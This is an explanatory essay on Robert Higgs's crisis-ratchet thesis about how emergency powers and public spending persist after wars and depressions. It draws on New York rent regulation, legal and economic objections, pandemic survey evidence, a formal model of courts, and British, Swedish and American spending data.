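# The crisis ratchet and emergency powers as a cost of exercising collective control

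## What is the crisis ratchet, and what is collective control?

The crisis ratchet is the claim that state power rises in a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back, to a level above its earlier path. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the fullest account of it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (2012; first published in 1987), which follows the United States government from the 1890s to the 1980s. Most of the book's examples are wars and depressions, but the same worry applies to any emergency in which a society gives its government unusual powers, which could include a crisis over artificial intelligence.

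Rent regulation in New York City illustrates the claim. Higgs, in *Government Growth*, dates the city's rent controls to the Second World War. In November 1943 the federal government froze rents across the city at their March 1943 levels under a 1942 price-control law (Barr, 2025). The federal rules expired after the war, but New York State kept controls on buildings that dated from before 1947. In 1962 state legislators gave the city responsibility for rent control. They declared in the New York State Senate's *Local Emergency Housing Rent Control Act* (1962) that an emergency "created by war" continued to exist, and called a return to free bargaining between landlord and tenant "still the objective of state policy". The act is still in force and requires the city to decide at least every three years whether the emergency persists. The New York City Council (2024) most recently decided that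 it did, and extended a companion law, the Rent Stabilization Law, to April 2027. In *New York City Council passes continuation of rent stabilization law*, CBS News quoted a spokesman for property owners as saying that the city has "a permanent housing emergency".

The wartime rent freeze of 1943 has almost disappeared, because an apartment whose tenant has left since 1971 generally comes under newer rules. Waickman's *Rent Regulation in NYC*, an undated set of slides from the city's housing agency, reports 20,000 tenants in rent-controlled apartments and 2.5 million in rent-stabilized ones, which fall under a 1969 law. But the declared emergency and the practice of setting rents by public authority lasted, and later legislators built on both.

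### The five stages

Higgs divides a crisis episode into five stages. A graph can show them, with time on the horizontal axis and some ideal measure of government on the vertical axis. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a straight line means growth at a constant percentage rate.

1. Normality before the crisis. Government grows steadily. Higgs does not claim that crises cause all of its growth.
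2. Expansion. Government grows abruptly, far above its earlier line.
3. Maturity. The enlarged government holds roughly level while the crisis lasts.
4. Retrenchment. Government shrinks a long way, but stops above the point it would have reached by then had the earlier growth simply continued.
5. Normality after the crisis. Steady growth resumes from the higher point, and government stays above the old line indefinitely, presumably until another crisis comes.

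In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs describes the whole sequence as "two steps forward, one step back". To fit the model, a government must shrink after a crisis, but not all the way back to its earlier size.

The comparison in the fourth stage is easy to get wrong, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an index of the size of government starts at 100 and grows 2% a year. A crisis pushes it up to 200, and ten years after the start it has fallen back to 140. Without the crisis it would have reached about 122 by then. The ratchet is the difference between 140 and 122, and is not measured from the starting value of 100. If the index had fallen to 115, government would be bigger than before the crisis, but there would be no ratchet, because ordinary growth would have taken the index to about 122.

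Higgs treats the fifth stage as critical because growth after the crisis determines whether the increase lasts. If the index resumes growth at 2% from 140, it stays about 15% above the old line permanently. If it grows at only 1% while the old line keeps rising at 2%, the gap closes in roughly 14 years. Higgs assumes equal growth rates before and after the crisis only for simplicity. In his historical account, the legacies of each crisis raised the growth rate of the calm years that followed, which would widen the gap.

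Nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis, so analysts have to extrapolate from the earlier trend, and the size of the ratchet depends on how they do it. Higgs suggests that the ordinary pressures for bigger government might have weakened if crises had not broken down resistance to them, in which case the true gap is larger than a simple extrapolation implies. But voters might just as easily have got the same programmes a decade later through ordinary politics, in which case the gap is smaller or only temporary. This uncertainty affects every test of the thesis, including the spending record.

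The model also assumes that the crisis ends. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce a set of papers that relax this assumption. In one, Christopher Coyne and Hall treat the American nuclear arsenal as the product of overlapping emergencies, in which a nuclear Soviet Union replaced Nazi Germany as the reason to build. In another, Yonk and Alec Stamm examine policy between the United States and China since the 1970s and find that each government's expansion works as a crisis for the other, so retrenchment has little chance to begin.

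### Size, scope and power

Higgs distinguishes three things that people conflate when they talk about big government. Size is how much a state spends, taxes and employs. Scope is the number of separate matters it tries to influence or control. Power is its authority and its practical capacity to compel. All three have grown over the past century, but at different speeds, and over short periods one can change without the others. For example, the Social Security Act of 1935, which created the American public pension system, immediately increased the federal government's scope and power but took about two decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

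A government raising an army can expand its power instead of its size. It can hire soldiers at whatever wage attracts enough of them, which increases its size, or draft them, which increases its power while keeping the wage bill down. Higgs makes this point about the American draft of 1917, which spared the government the expense of paying soldiers a market wage. Judged by spending alone, a government that drafts its soldiers would look smaller than one that hires them.

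Hall and Yonk collect figures that show roughly how far the measures can diverge. The federal government employed 1.9 million people in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, an increase of a little more than half. Over nearly the same period, the Federal Register, the government's official record of rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages a year to 90,402. Page counts are a crude measure of scope, since a long rule may loosen restrictions as well as tighten them, but wordier rules alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold rise.

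Higgs has complained that economists keep missing the distinction. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he writes that they took his thesis for a claim about spending and rejected it when some crisis did not lastingly change the spending trend. He is right about the definitions. New York's rent regulation barely affects the budget, so a study of public spending would miss it. But spending is recorded in long, comparable series, while scope and power have no agreed index, so a defender of the thesis can always switch from a measure that shows no ratchet to one that nobody can check. The fair procedure is to say beforehand whether a piece of evidence concerns size, scope or power. Budgets are evidence about size and the duration of emergency laws is evidence about power, and a finding about either one settles little about the other.

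### Collective control and its price

People hand powers to governments in a crisis because they want something done that they cannot do individually. Collective control is a population's ability, through its institutions, to choose a course and have it followed. This control is latent until it is used. A country that could ration petrol next month, but has no reason to, has latent control over its petrol. It exercises that control once officials issue coupons and drivers and filling stations comply.

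On a large scale, a small number of people have to exercise collective control. A hundred million citizens cannot set the price of steel or decide which factory gets the rubber, and in a war somebody must decide these things within days. The US Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act in 1942, and in April 1943, Higgs recounts, a single presidential order brought virtually all wages and prices under federal control. Citizens tend to welcome this at the time. Higgs observes that in an emergency they ask for more action and less debate and consultation. Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, complained in 1932 that people treated any plea for deliberation over emergency measures as obstruction. Officials who face less debate are freer to follow their own idea of the public interest, which may differ from the public's.

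Exercising collective control may therefore lead to its loss. The public temporarily gives a few people the power to make decisions to get through the crisis, and those people may keep that power afterward. That would concentrate control, meaning that decisions would need the agreement of fewer people or bodies.

The crisis ratchet weakens collective control only if three things happen: the public delegates power, the delegation outlasts the crisis, and the lasting delegation leaves the public with less control than it had before. Arguments about the ratchet often establish one of these and assume the others. If the public delegated power in two-thirds of crises, and each later step followed two-thirds of the time, all three would happen in fewer than a third of crises.

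A crisis can pass without any delegation of new powers. During the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18% of the workforce and columns of jobless men marched towards Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused them, kept the gold standard and resisted a federal income tax. Higgs argues from this episode that a crisis enlarges government only where prevailing ideas already favour a larger one. A government may also respond to a crisis by doing more of what it already does, with more money but no new authority.

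Emergency measures do not always persist. American officials dismantled much of the system of wartime economic controls soon after 1945, although the effective income tax stayed and Congress had passed a new draft law by 1948. Rent regulation offers a clearer comparison, because New York State permits it only where the vacancy rate is 5% or lower. Barr writes that New York City's rate has not risen above that line since the Second World War, and the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *2026 Housing Supply Report* puts it at 1.41% for 2023. In Kingston, a small city in the same state, a survey found a rate of 7%, above the threshold, and the housing emergency there ended, as The Real Deal reported in *Fans of Rent Control Fret as Kingston Housing Emergency Ends* (2025).

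Discussions of the ratchet most often skip the last step, from lasting power to lost public control. A state can keep a crisis power for eighty years and still use it as voters wish. In June 2026 New York's Rent Guidelines Board, which sets the permitted increases for stabilized apartments, voted 7 to 1 to freeze rents on about a million of them. Pascus (2026), in *NYC Rent Guidelines Board Votes on Unprecedented Rent Freeze*, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had promised the freeze in his election campaign and had since appointed six of the board's nine members. A majority chose this policy and got it. Higgs himself notes that the vote spread to more people as governments grew, so for much of that time states were becoming both larger and more answerable.

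The freeze also shows why the third step is hard to judge. Christina Smyth, who represented landlords on the board, resigned hours before the vote and wrote that the campaign had settled the outcome and that the hearings and data were "theater". If she is right, the event supports two opposite readings. Voters steered the power more directly than usual, but fewer people's agreement counted, because a body designed to weigh evidence had merely carried out the mayor's promise. A crisis power can thus increase responsiveness to voters while reducing the number of independent checks.

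Higgs would object to calling this outcome harmless. He measures loss against individual rights and limited government, and he calls the American system that emerged from the crises "participatory fascism". By that standard, a landlord who may not raise the rent has lost something, no matter how many tenants voted for the restriction. Collective control is a different standard, which depends on whether the population governs the state, not on whether it governs well or treats minorities fairly. Someone can therefore accept every stage of Higgs's model and object to how voters use their power, but still think that voters remain in control.

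Under a different arrangement from New York's, the official who holds an emergency power could also decide when the emergency is over and postpone the election that might remove him. The public would lose a great deal even if the government spent no more and regulated no additional industries. The facts that matter for the third step are who can end the power, who can remove the people who hold it, and whether outsiders can find out how they use it.

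## Why would power taken in a crisis not be given back?

Suppose an official who keeps a crisis power would gain B, but would have a probability p of incurring a penalty C from voters, legislators or judges. An official who weighs only these things gives the power back when p × C exceeds B.

Suppose, as an illustration, that keeping the power is worth 10 to the holder, and that doing so carries a one in two chance of a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 20, so the holder returns the power. Now suppose the holder finds new uses for the power, which raises its value to the holder to 15, and the public loses interest, which lowers the chance of a penalty to one in four. The expected penalty is now 10, so the holder keeps the power. Neither change would have been enough alone. With only the new uses, the expected penalty of 20 would still have exceeded the value of 15, and the holder would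 have returned the power. With only the loss of public interest, the value and the expected penalty would both have been 10. Several weak influences can therefore combine to make a power last.

American emergency law is a real example of a falling p. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a president's declared emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. The Supreme Court removed that option in 1983 when it held that all legislative action must go to the president, as the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell* recounts. A president can now veto an attempt to end his own emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him.

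Some officials hand power back because they think they should, and for them B is small or negative. For the rest, a theory of the ratchet has to explain why p × C stays below B after the danger has passed.

### The objection that nothing stops power from falling

Civil libertarians had objected that each time judges defer to the executive in an emergency, the executive becomes permanently stronger. *Accommodating Emergencies*, by the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), defends such deference and was written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It argues that this ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise and prevents them from falling, equivalent to the pawl in a mechanical ratchet, a catch that lets the wheel turn only one way.

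The ratchet is harder to explain than it looks, because most obvious explanations work in both directions. Legislators who grant a power because danger makes it worthwhile should withdraw it when the danger ends, and any inertia that stops them from withdrawing it should also have stopped them from granting it. Posner and Vermeule add that the ratchet theory makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who consent to constitutional change in an emergency. Presumably, people who expected a power to outlast the emergency would grant less of it or set a time limit.

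Posner and Vermeule suggest that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power more plausibly than a series of emergencies does. They also suggest that people who fear the ratchet overlook the possibility of an opposite trend, the rise of individual rights. Their objection concerns legal power, chiefly the American president's, so it does not directly address claims about public spending. They do not dispute that power rises in a crisis. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

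A year after the original article, Posner and Vermeule came close to supplying a mechanism themselves in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004). They credit the Great Depression with social security, labour regulation and the administrative state, all of which outlived it, and argue that emergencies allow such change by unsettling an entrenched status quo. If law is hard to change in normal times and easy to change in a crisis, whatever people demand during the crisis gets through, and the ordinary obstacles to change protect it afterwards. Inertia does hinder both expanding and reducing government power, but a crisis suspends it just when most of the pressure is for more government action.

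This answers part of the objection, though the same inertia can preserve new rights as well as new state powers. Posner and Vermeule note that the right to vote often expands during or after wars, because soldiers have a strong claim to it, and that this gain also tends to last. They conclude that lasting change from emergencies is often good. A critic of emergency powers could accept their history and their explanation of why changes last, but still dispute that conclusion.

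### Taxes that people get used to

The British economists Peacock and Wiseman found that Britain's public spending shifted upwards after large wars, which they called the displacement effect. They also found that neither the direct costs of war nor permanent influences on spending could fully explain the shift, so in *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories* (1961) they looked for an explanation in taxation.

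One explanation is that governments in peacetime would often like to spend more, but citizens will tolerate only so much tax. During a war, people accept taxes they would otherwise have resisted, and by the time it ends they are used to paying more. Military spending then falls by more than taxes do, which leaves the government with money for other purposes.

Peacock and Wiseman illustrate the change in attitudes with the economist Robert Giffen, who suggested before the First World War that the state could reasonably take 10% of national income. Some authorities considered this share extreme. After the war the state took two to three times that share without general disapproval, and an official committee concluded in 1927 that taxation was not a main cause of industry's difficulties. After the Second World War the share approached 40%.

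They also describe an inspection effect, in which a crisis forces a government to examine its arrangements and try new ones. During the First World War, British officials learned how to assess people on lower incomes for income tax, and the tax covered those people permanently. During the Second World War, the government introduced pay-as-you-earn, under which employers deduct income tax from wages, and a purchase tax that it described as temporary.

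The inspection effect answers Posner and Vermeule's challenge fairly well. Setting up a system of wage deductions is expensive and disruptive, but running it costs much less once employers have the forms and the clerks. People still know how to run it when peace returns. B in the return condition has risen, because the same revenue now takes less effort to collect.

The tolerable burden is a weaker mechanism, since people who got used to high taxes in five years of war might get used to low ones in five years of peace. Peacock and Wiseman themselves report that the Napoleonic Wars caused no observable permanent increase in the government's share of the British economy. They suggest that heavy interest payments on war debt may have hidden a shift towards other spending, but they do not think this fully explains the result. For most of the nineteenth century, members of Parliament widely accepted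 that governments should spend as little as possible, and advocates of this view warned that wartime spending might continue into peace. From the 1880s that attitude gave way to greater acceptance of government spending, and in 1884 Parliament extended the vote to many more people, who were more likely to favour spending that benefited them.

So a war produced a lasting increase only when the government wanted the money and a large part of the electorate wanted what it would buy. This supports Posner and Vermeule's emphasis on long-term trends, although here the trend and the crisis worked together. Peacock and Wiseman doubt that anyone can say with confidence that Britain would have had no National Health Service without the Second World War.

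### Hidden costs and changed beliefs

Higgs, whose five stages of a crisis include an incomplete retrenchment, puts more weight on how much of the cost citizens can see. A government at war needs labour and materials. It could buy them and tax the public to pay for them, but the higher the tax, the more people would ask whether the policy was worth it. So officials resort to commands. Price caps and steel allocations, like the draft of 1917, put much of the cost on private people and keep it out of the budget. Citizens may accept such commands even if they would have refused the tax, because they underestimate what the commands cost.

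This account convincingly explains why governments choose commands during a crisis, but it is weaker on why they would keep them. Shortages become more obvious the longer a price ceiling lasts, and a man in his second year of compulsory service knows what he has given up. The controls that American officials dropped soon after 1945 had hidden their costs as well as any others. Concealing costs makes voters less likely to punish an official, but it works best at the start.

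Higgs's other explanation, a change in ideology, better fits the years after a crisis. People who live under emergency controls come to think of them as normal. If the country wins the war, they give the controls some of the credit, and the officials who ran them become experienced advocates for them. The next time something goes wrong, fewer people object in principle. A standard example is the War Industries Board, which directed American industrial production during the First World War. The government closed it soon after the armistice, but the idea survived. In 1933 Hugh Johnson, an army officer who had worked with the board, took charge of the National Recovery Administration, which set industrial codes to fight the Depression.

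A lasting change in belief would certainly keep government from shrinking back after a crisis, but such a change is hard to observe. It is circular to infer the change from the larger government and then use it to explain the larger government. Long-term trends could also have changed people's beliefs without any crisis. Surveys that track opinion through an emergency provide a more independent test.

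### Does consent outlast the fear?

The largest body of such evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on around 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. A longer questionnaire in March and April 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any rating above 5 as willingness.

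At the start of the pandemic, 77% of respondents on average were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms to protect society's health. The share was highest in China (83%) and lowest in Japan (42%), and was about 61% in the United States. In the weekly survey as a whole, 57% were willing to suspend democratic procedures and give their president or prime minister more power during such a crisis.

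Frightened people might differ from calm ones in other ways, so the researchers used two methods to isolate the effect of fear. One used weekly deaths in each respondent's region. With controls for the week, the region, earlier deaths and government restrictions, a sudden local rise in deaths works roughly like a random increase in fear. By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in worry about health (a typical difference between respondents) raised respondents' willingness to sacrifice their own rights by 10.5 percentage points and their willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 22.9 points.

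The other method was an experiment in the longer survey. The researchers randomly chose half the respondents outside China to read about exponential spread and overwhelmed hospitals. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 points, to give up privacy by 20.3 points, and to accept the suspension of democratic procedures by 13.8 points, though the last estimate is less certain. The reading material itself had a much smaller effect. It raised worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and so raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by about 2 points.

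People probably meant roughly what they said. In a separate validation study, answers to the survey questions correlated with decisions about donating $1,000 of research money to civil liberties groups and about circulating petitions against pandemic restrictions.

People's willingness to give up rights fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation from the end of March to mid-June 2020, as cases and worries declined. Alsan and colleagues describe each person as having a threshold of danger above which they will give up a particular liberty. If the perceived danger drops below that threshold, consent ends. Consent would outlast the danger only if the crisis had also lowered the threshold, and the study does not distinguish between a lowered threshold and an unchanged one.

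On this evidence, the public grants power roughly in proportion to its fear and then starts to change its mind. That counts against a rapid, permanent change in ideology, though ten months of data cannot rule out a slower one. It also suggests that people are less irrational than some versions of the ratchet require. But the survey questions were about sacrifices "during a crisis like the current one", so respondents who said yes had not agreed to permanent ones. Alsan and colleagues conclude that governments need safeguards to make sure restrictions end when the crisis subsides.

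Willingness to give up rights also differed between groups. In the longer survey, the poorest quarter of people by income were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and in the United States Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white respondents. Supporters of the governing party were 4 points more willing. So a majority can approve an emergency power while the people with the fewest other ways to influence a government object to it.

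### People who depend on the programme

When a crisis programme continues after consent fades, its defenders are usually the staff it hired and the group it pays or protects. These people stand to lose a great deal when the crisis ends, so they have good reason to organize. The people who bear the burden may each lose too little to make protest worthwhile. The defenders then find other justifications for the programme. A columnist in the Concord Monitor (2026) describes emergency measures as acquiring "new constituencies, new rationales and new uses".

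That column is more assertion than evidence, but New York's rent regulation fits its description. The wartime freeze created a group of tenants with frozen rents to lose, and a candidate for mayor can now win votes by promising another freeze.

This mechanism is the clearest answer to Posner and Vermeule. The programme itself creates the group that would resist its repeal, so that group could not have influenced the programme's creation. In the return condition, B rises because an official who keeps the programme keeps its supporters, and p falls because those supporters will help defend him.

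Spending departments can also become harder to refuse inside government. Peacock and Wiseman quote Stanley Baldwin, who in 1919 was a junior minister at the British Treasury, on how the cabinet had changed since the time of William Gladstone, the leading Victorian advocate of thrift in government. Baldwin thought that a minister who asked the cabinet to overrule Gladstone on spending would have lost nine times out of ten, but that by 1919 the cabinet's natural bias was in favour of the expenditure.

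Beneficiaries explain only part of why crisis powers persist, however. Controls also create opponents, such as manufacturers who want to raise prices and conscripts who want to go home, and after 1945 the opponents mostly won. The mechanism should therefore protect programmes that please a large or well-organized group, but offer little protection to those that annoy one. It also applies more naturally to subsidies and regulations than to detention without trial, which benefits few people outside the government. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak 2025) examines both interests and ideas in state responses to crisis, which seems sensible given how much each leaves out.

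### The loaded weapon

A power can survive as law even if nobody in particular benefits from it. In 1942 the US Army ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave much of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed in his home area, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944).

Justice Robert Jackson's dissent amounts to a theory of the ratchet. He argued that a military order, however unconstitutional, is unlikely to outlast the emergency. But once judges approve the order, they establish a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later authority that can plausibly claim an urgent need. Jackson did not think judges could have stopped the army in wartime, but he wanted them to refuse to call its actions lawful.

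On this view, the power itself can lapse completely. The government closed the camps, and for years nothing visible remained. But in the next emergency, a president would have a ruling to cite. Bradley (2013) describes a broader concern that a precedent from a perceived emergency could also distort the law in more normal times.

Posner and Vermeule's objection has some force here, because judges can confine a wartime ruling to wartime or repudiate it. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was wrong the day it was decided, but he did so in an opinion that upheld a presidential ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, saw strong parallels between the two cases. Precedent helps keep emergency powers in place only if judges find it easier to approve a power than to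 withdraw their approval.

### A model in which the court always gives way

In *Executive Absolutism* (2020), the political scientists Howell, Shepsle and Wolton built a formal model of precedent in which no one panics or makes a mistake. Its two players are a politician and a court. Authority over an area of policy runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the politician starts with none and always wants more. The court has an ideal level of authority, κ, based on its reading of the constitution. Events shift that ideal by θ, which varies randomly from one period to the next and is high in a war or a slump. If the actual level of authority is y, the court's payoff for the period is −(y − κ − θ)², so the court does worse the further y is from its shifted ideal, κ + θ.

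Each period has the same steps:

1. Both players observe θ.
2. The politician claims some level of authority.
3. The court upholds the claim or overturns it.
4. If the court upholds it, the politician has that much authority permanently. If the court overturns it, authority returns to its previous maximum and can never grow again.

Authority eventually reaches 1 with certainty in every equilibrium of the model. The court can slow the process because the politician expects it to overturn a claim that goes too far, and so asks for less.

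An invented example shows why the court gives way. Suppose its ideal is 0.30, the politician already has 0.40, and times are calm, so θ is 0. The politician claims 0.41. If the court agrees, its loss for the period rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0121. If it refuses, authority stays at 0.40 through every future war and epidemic, including one in which the court would badly want the government to have more. The politician can always make a claim small enough that the court's immediate loss is less than what it would lose by giving up the flexibility to expand authority later. The court approves and faces the same choice in the next period.

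The model answers Posner and Vermeule's complaint that ratchet theories make implausible assumptions about rationality, because both players are rational, look ahead and know where the process will end. It is less successful at supplying the mechanism they demanded. Howell and colleagues derive the rise in authority but assume that it never falls, since a court in the model cannot withdraw what it has approved. They defend this assumption by arguing that American judges hardly ever disallow a presidential power they have previously authorized. They acknowledge that complete absolutism would be impossible by definition if a court could reverse itself even after the politician had gained full authority.

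The result also depends on the possibility of extreme emergencies. The court accepts a claim to full authority when θ is at least [(1 + a)/2 − κ]/(1 − β), where a is the politician's current authority and β is the weight that the players give to the next period compared with this one. With the numbers above and β at 0.9, the threshold is 4, which is enormous given that the whole range of authority is only 1 unit long. The shock must be this large because one period of relief has to outweigh an indefinite future of excessive executive power. Howell and colleagues assume that shocks larger than 1/(1 − β), which is 10 in this example, can occur, however rarely. If the worst possible emergency is milder, the court may at some point refuse to go further, although the model does not guarantee it.

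Relaxing other assumptions changes less than one might expect. When Howell and colleagues let a court reject one claim without ruling out smaller ones later, the court still always approves some expansion, though they can no longer prove that authority must reach 1. Elections help only if incumbents are likely enough to lose, because a politician who expects to be replaced has reason to fear what an opponent would do with the same powers. The model leaves out legislatures, parties and public opinion. It therefore describes what happens when courts are the last remaining check, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are.

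The severity of the court's penalty is part of the problem. In the return condition, a larger C makes a holder more likely to give power up if p stays the same. But the penalty in this model is a permanent freeze, which is so drastic that the court will not impose it for a small overreach. In that case p is zero, so increasing C has no effect.

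## Did wars and economic crises leave governments permanently larger?

Public spending stayed higher after some wars, but there is much weaker evidence that it stays higher after recessions and financial crises. Both findings depend on an estimate of what the government would have spent without the crisis.

In a hypothetical example, a government spends 10% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) just before a war and 15% ten years later, a rise of 5 points. If the share was already climbing by 0.2 points a year, it would have reached 12% without the war. The trend then accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the ratchet for at most 3. Even those 3 may have another cause, such as an increase in the number of pensioners or voters. If the share had been climbing by 0.5 points a year, the trend would account for all 5 points, leaving no ratchet.

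Recessions also make a ratchet harder to detect, because they lower GDP and so raise the government's share of it even when spending stays the same. A government that spends 40 out of a GDP of 100 has a share of 40%. If GDP falls to 95 and spending doesn't change, the share rises to 42.1%, then returns to 40% when GDP recovers. Researchers therefore have to wait for the recovery before looking for a ratchet, and the longer they wait, the more time other causes have to affect spending.

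### Britain's rising plateaus

Peacock and Wiseman based the displacement effect on British figures from 1890 to 1955. On their chart, inflation-adjusted spending per head peaks in each world war, then settles at a higher level than before the war. *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (1961) gives spending per head as £5.9 in 1910, £12.9 in 1920 and £23.8 in 1950, all in 1900 prices. Spending per head quadrupled in those forty years, while output per head rose by about a third.

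Even after Peacock and Wiseman subtracted defence and the costs left over from the wars, government spending was higher after each war than before it. Those costs included war pensions, later compensation for war damage, and interest on the national debt, which took almost 30% of all government spending just after the First World War. The remainder was roughly civil spending, and they looked for another explanation for its growth.

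But civil spending per head was already growing by about 3.4% a year between 1890 and 1910. The table gives their figures in pounds per head at 1900 prices. The last column, added here, continues the 1890 to 1910 growth rate.

| Year | All government spending | Civil spending | Civil spending on the 1890–1910 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 3.6 | 2.0 | |
| 1910 | 5.9 | 3.9 | |
| 1920 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
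| 1928 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 1938 | 17.9 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 1950 | 23.8 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| 1955 | 25.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |

This calculation shows hardly any ratchet in civil spending, which was 5% above the projected line in 1950 and below it in the other years. But if the trend starts in 1900 instead of 1890, the growth rate drops to 2.7% a year and the projection for 1950 drops to £11.1. Actual civil spending was about 40% higher than that. The size of the ratchet therefore depends heavily on the starting year, and Peacock and Wiseman have too few figures from before 1914 to settle which year is better.

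Civil spending also might not have kept growing by 3.4% a year in peacetime. Output per head grew by only about 0.7% a year from 1890 to 1910, and civil spending cannot outpace the economy by that much indefinitely. The wars may have sustained an increase that would otherwise have slowed, in which case their effect would not be visible in the steady line in the table.

Total spending gives the displacement effect more support, but much of the increase after 1945 was military. Defence spending rose from £1.6 per head in 1910 to £6.9 in 1955. Peacock and Wiseman hesitated to leave defence out, because a government has to consider its whole tax bill and would probably have spent more on other things if it had spent less on the armed forces. But the Cold War had begun by 1955, and military spending against a danger that still exists is not a ratchet in Higgs's sense, because his comparison begins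 after the crisis has ended.

### Longer records and better tests

A longer series provides more peacetime years from which to estimate the trend. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tracked government spending as a share of GDP from 1830 to 2006 in Britain and from 1800 to 2006 in Sweden. Displacement requires sharp increases that later decreases do not fully reverse, so they plotted each year's share against its previous peak. Britain's share clearly shifted upwards with the First World War. They found a shift after the Second World War only if they ignored the existing upward trend.

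In *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, Henry and Olekalns (2010) found four structural breaks, or dates at which the behaviour of a series changes, in Britain's spending share since 1836. Two coincided with major social upheavals. In an earlier working paper, *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom*, they had described all four as instances of displacement. The later reading is more careful because Peacock and Wiseman's hypothesis is about upheavals, and two breaks without one suggest that something else can also shift spending. Even a break that coincides with a war might come from another change at about the same time.

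Another approach is to ask how long an unexpected change in spending lasts. In its simplest form, the model is

share this year = a + λ × share last year + shock

where a is a constant and λ measures persistence. If λ is 1, a shock raises the share permanently. If λ is 0.9, about 35% of the shock remains after ten years, so a 5-point jump has shrunk to less than 2 points. Durevall and Henrekson report that Goff (1998) applied a test of this kind to American data from 1889 to 1995 and found support for a ratchet, particularly after 1930.

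They have two objections to Goff's conclusion. The first is that in a model with a high λ, an unexpected cut persists as much as an unexpected increase, so persistence explains growth only if upward shocks are more common or larger than downward ones. Posner and Vermeule made a similar point about law when they asked what stops a power from falling. The second is that spending may persist only because something that drives it persists, such as population growth, and a model with one variable cannot distinguish this from persistence in spending itself.

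In *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori tested for asymmetry by comparing how much American taxes rose for each unit of military build-up with how much they fell for each unit of later military cuts. As a hypothetical example, suppose defence spending rises by 30% of GDP and taxes rise by 12% of GDP, or 0.4 points for each point of defence. After the war, defence spending falls by 20 points. If taxes responded equally in both directions, they would fall by 8 points. If they fall by only 4, the other 4 points are a ratchet. Unlike the British totals, this measure does not count taxes that stay high merely because the army stays large.

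Around the Second World War, they found ratchets in taxes, total revenue and spending on veterans. Transfers (payments such as pensions and benefits) shrank as a share of GDP during the build-up, then grew by more than that as the war effort ended. They found no ratchets of this kind around the First World War, and suggest two explanations for the difference. More Americans could vote by the 1940s, and the Great Depression may have permanently changed ideas about social justice. Either would mean that the war had a lasting effect only in combination with an earlier political change. Because the two wars differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which mattered.

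Britain's clearest displacement came with the First World War, but the American ratchets came with the Second. If large wars always left governments permanently larger, we would not expect this. Some of the difference may come from the researchers' different ways of measuring the change.

### Do recessions add up to a ratchet?

Some economists suggest that government spending ratchets upwards more often than Peacock and Wiseman thought. Richard Bird argued in the early 1970s that spending plans take time to adjust when the economy slows, so each downturn raises the government's share of GDP. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner blamed politicians for running deficits in bad years without matching surpluses in good ones. On either account, a recession must raise the share by more than an equally large boom lowers it. For example, if a recession adds 3 points and the boom removes 2, the share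 rises by 1 point each cycle.

Durevall and Henrekson tested this by estimating separate responses to years when income per head was above trend and years when it was below. In Sweden, the difference between the overall responses was not statistically significant in any period. In Britain, it was significant between the wars, but that sample was very small.

The strongest evidence of asymmetry comes from Britain after the Second World War, where asymmetry accounted for almost 10 percentage points, or 70%, of the growth in the spending share from 1948 to 1984. However, the asymmetry arose because spending grew quickly in good years, not because governments kept the increases they had made in bad ones. Prosperity therefore seems to have caused this part of the growth, rather than crises as the ratchet thesis claims.

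Higgs would object to part of this method. In his 2008 blog post *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complains that economists treat national emergencies as outliers and remove them from the data before looking for a long-run cause. Durevall and Henrekson left the First World War out of their regressions and used dummy variables to set aside the exceptional years of the Second, so their regressions are evidence about recessions. For the world wars they rely on graphs, which cannot separate a war's effect from other changes in the same decade.

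Their work identifies some of these other changes. Spending as a share of GDP broadly rose with income per head from the 1860s to 1913, and again from 1920 to the early 1970s. After that, the relationship held only once they adjusted for the number of children and pensioners relative to people of working age. A state that runs schools and pays pensions will spend more when there are more schoolchildren and pensioners, even without a crisis. Anyone who extrapolates a pre-war trend assumes that such influences would have continued unchanged.

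### The Swedish counterexample

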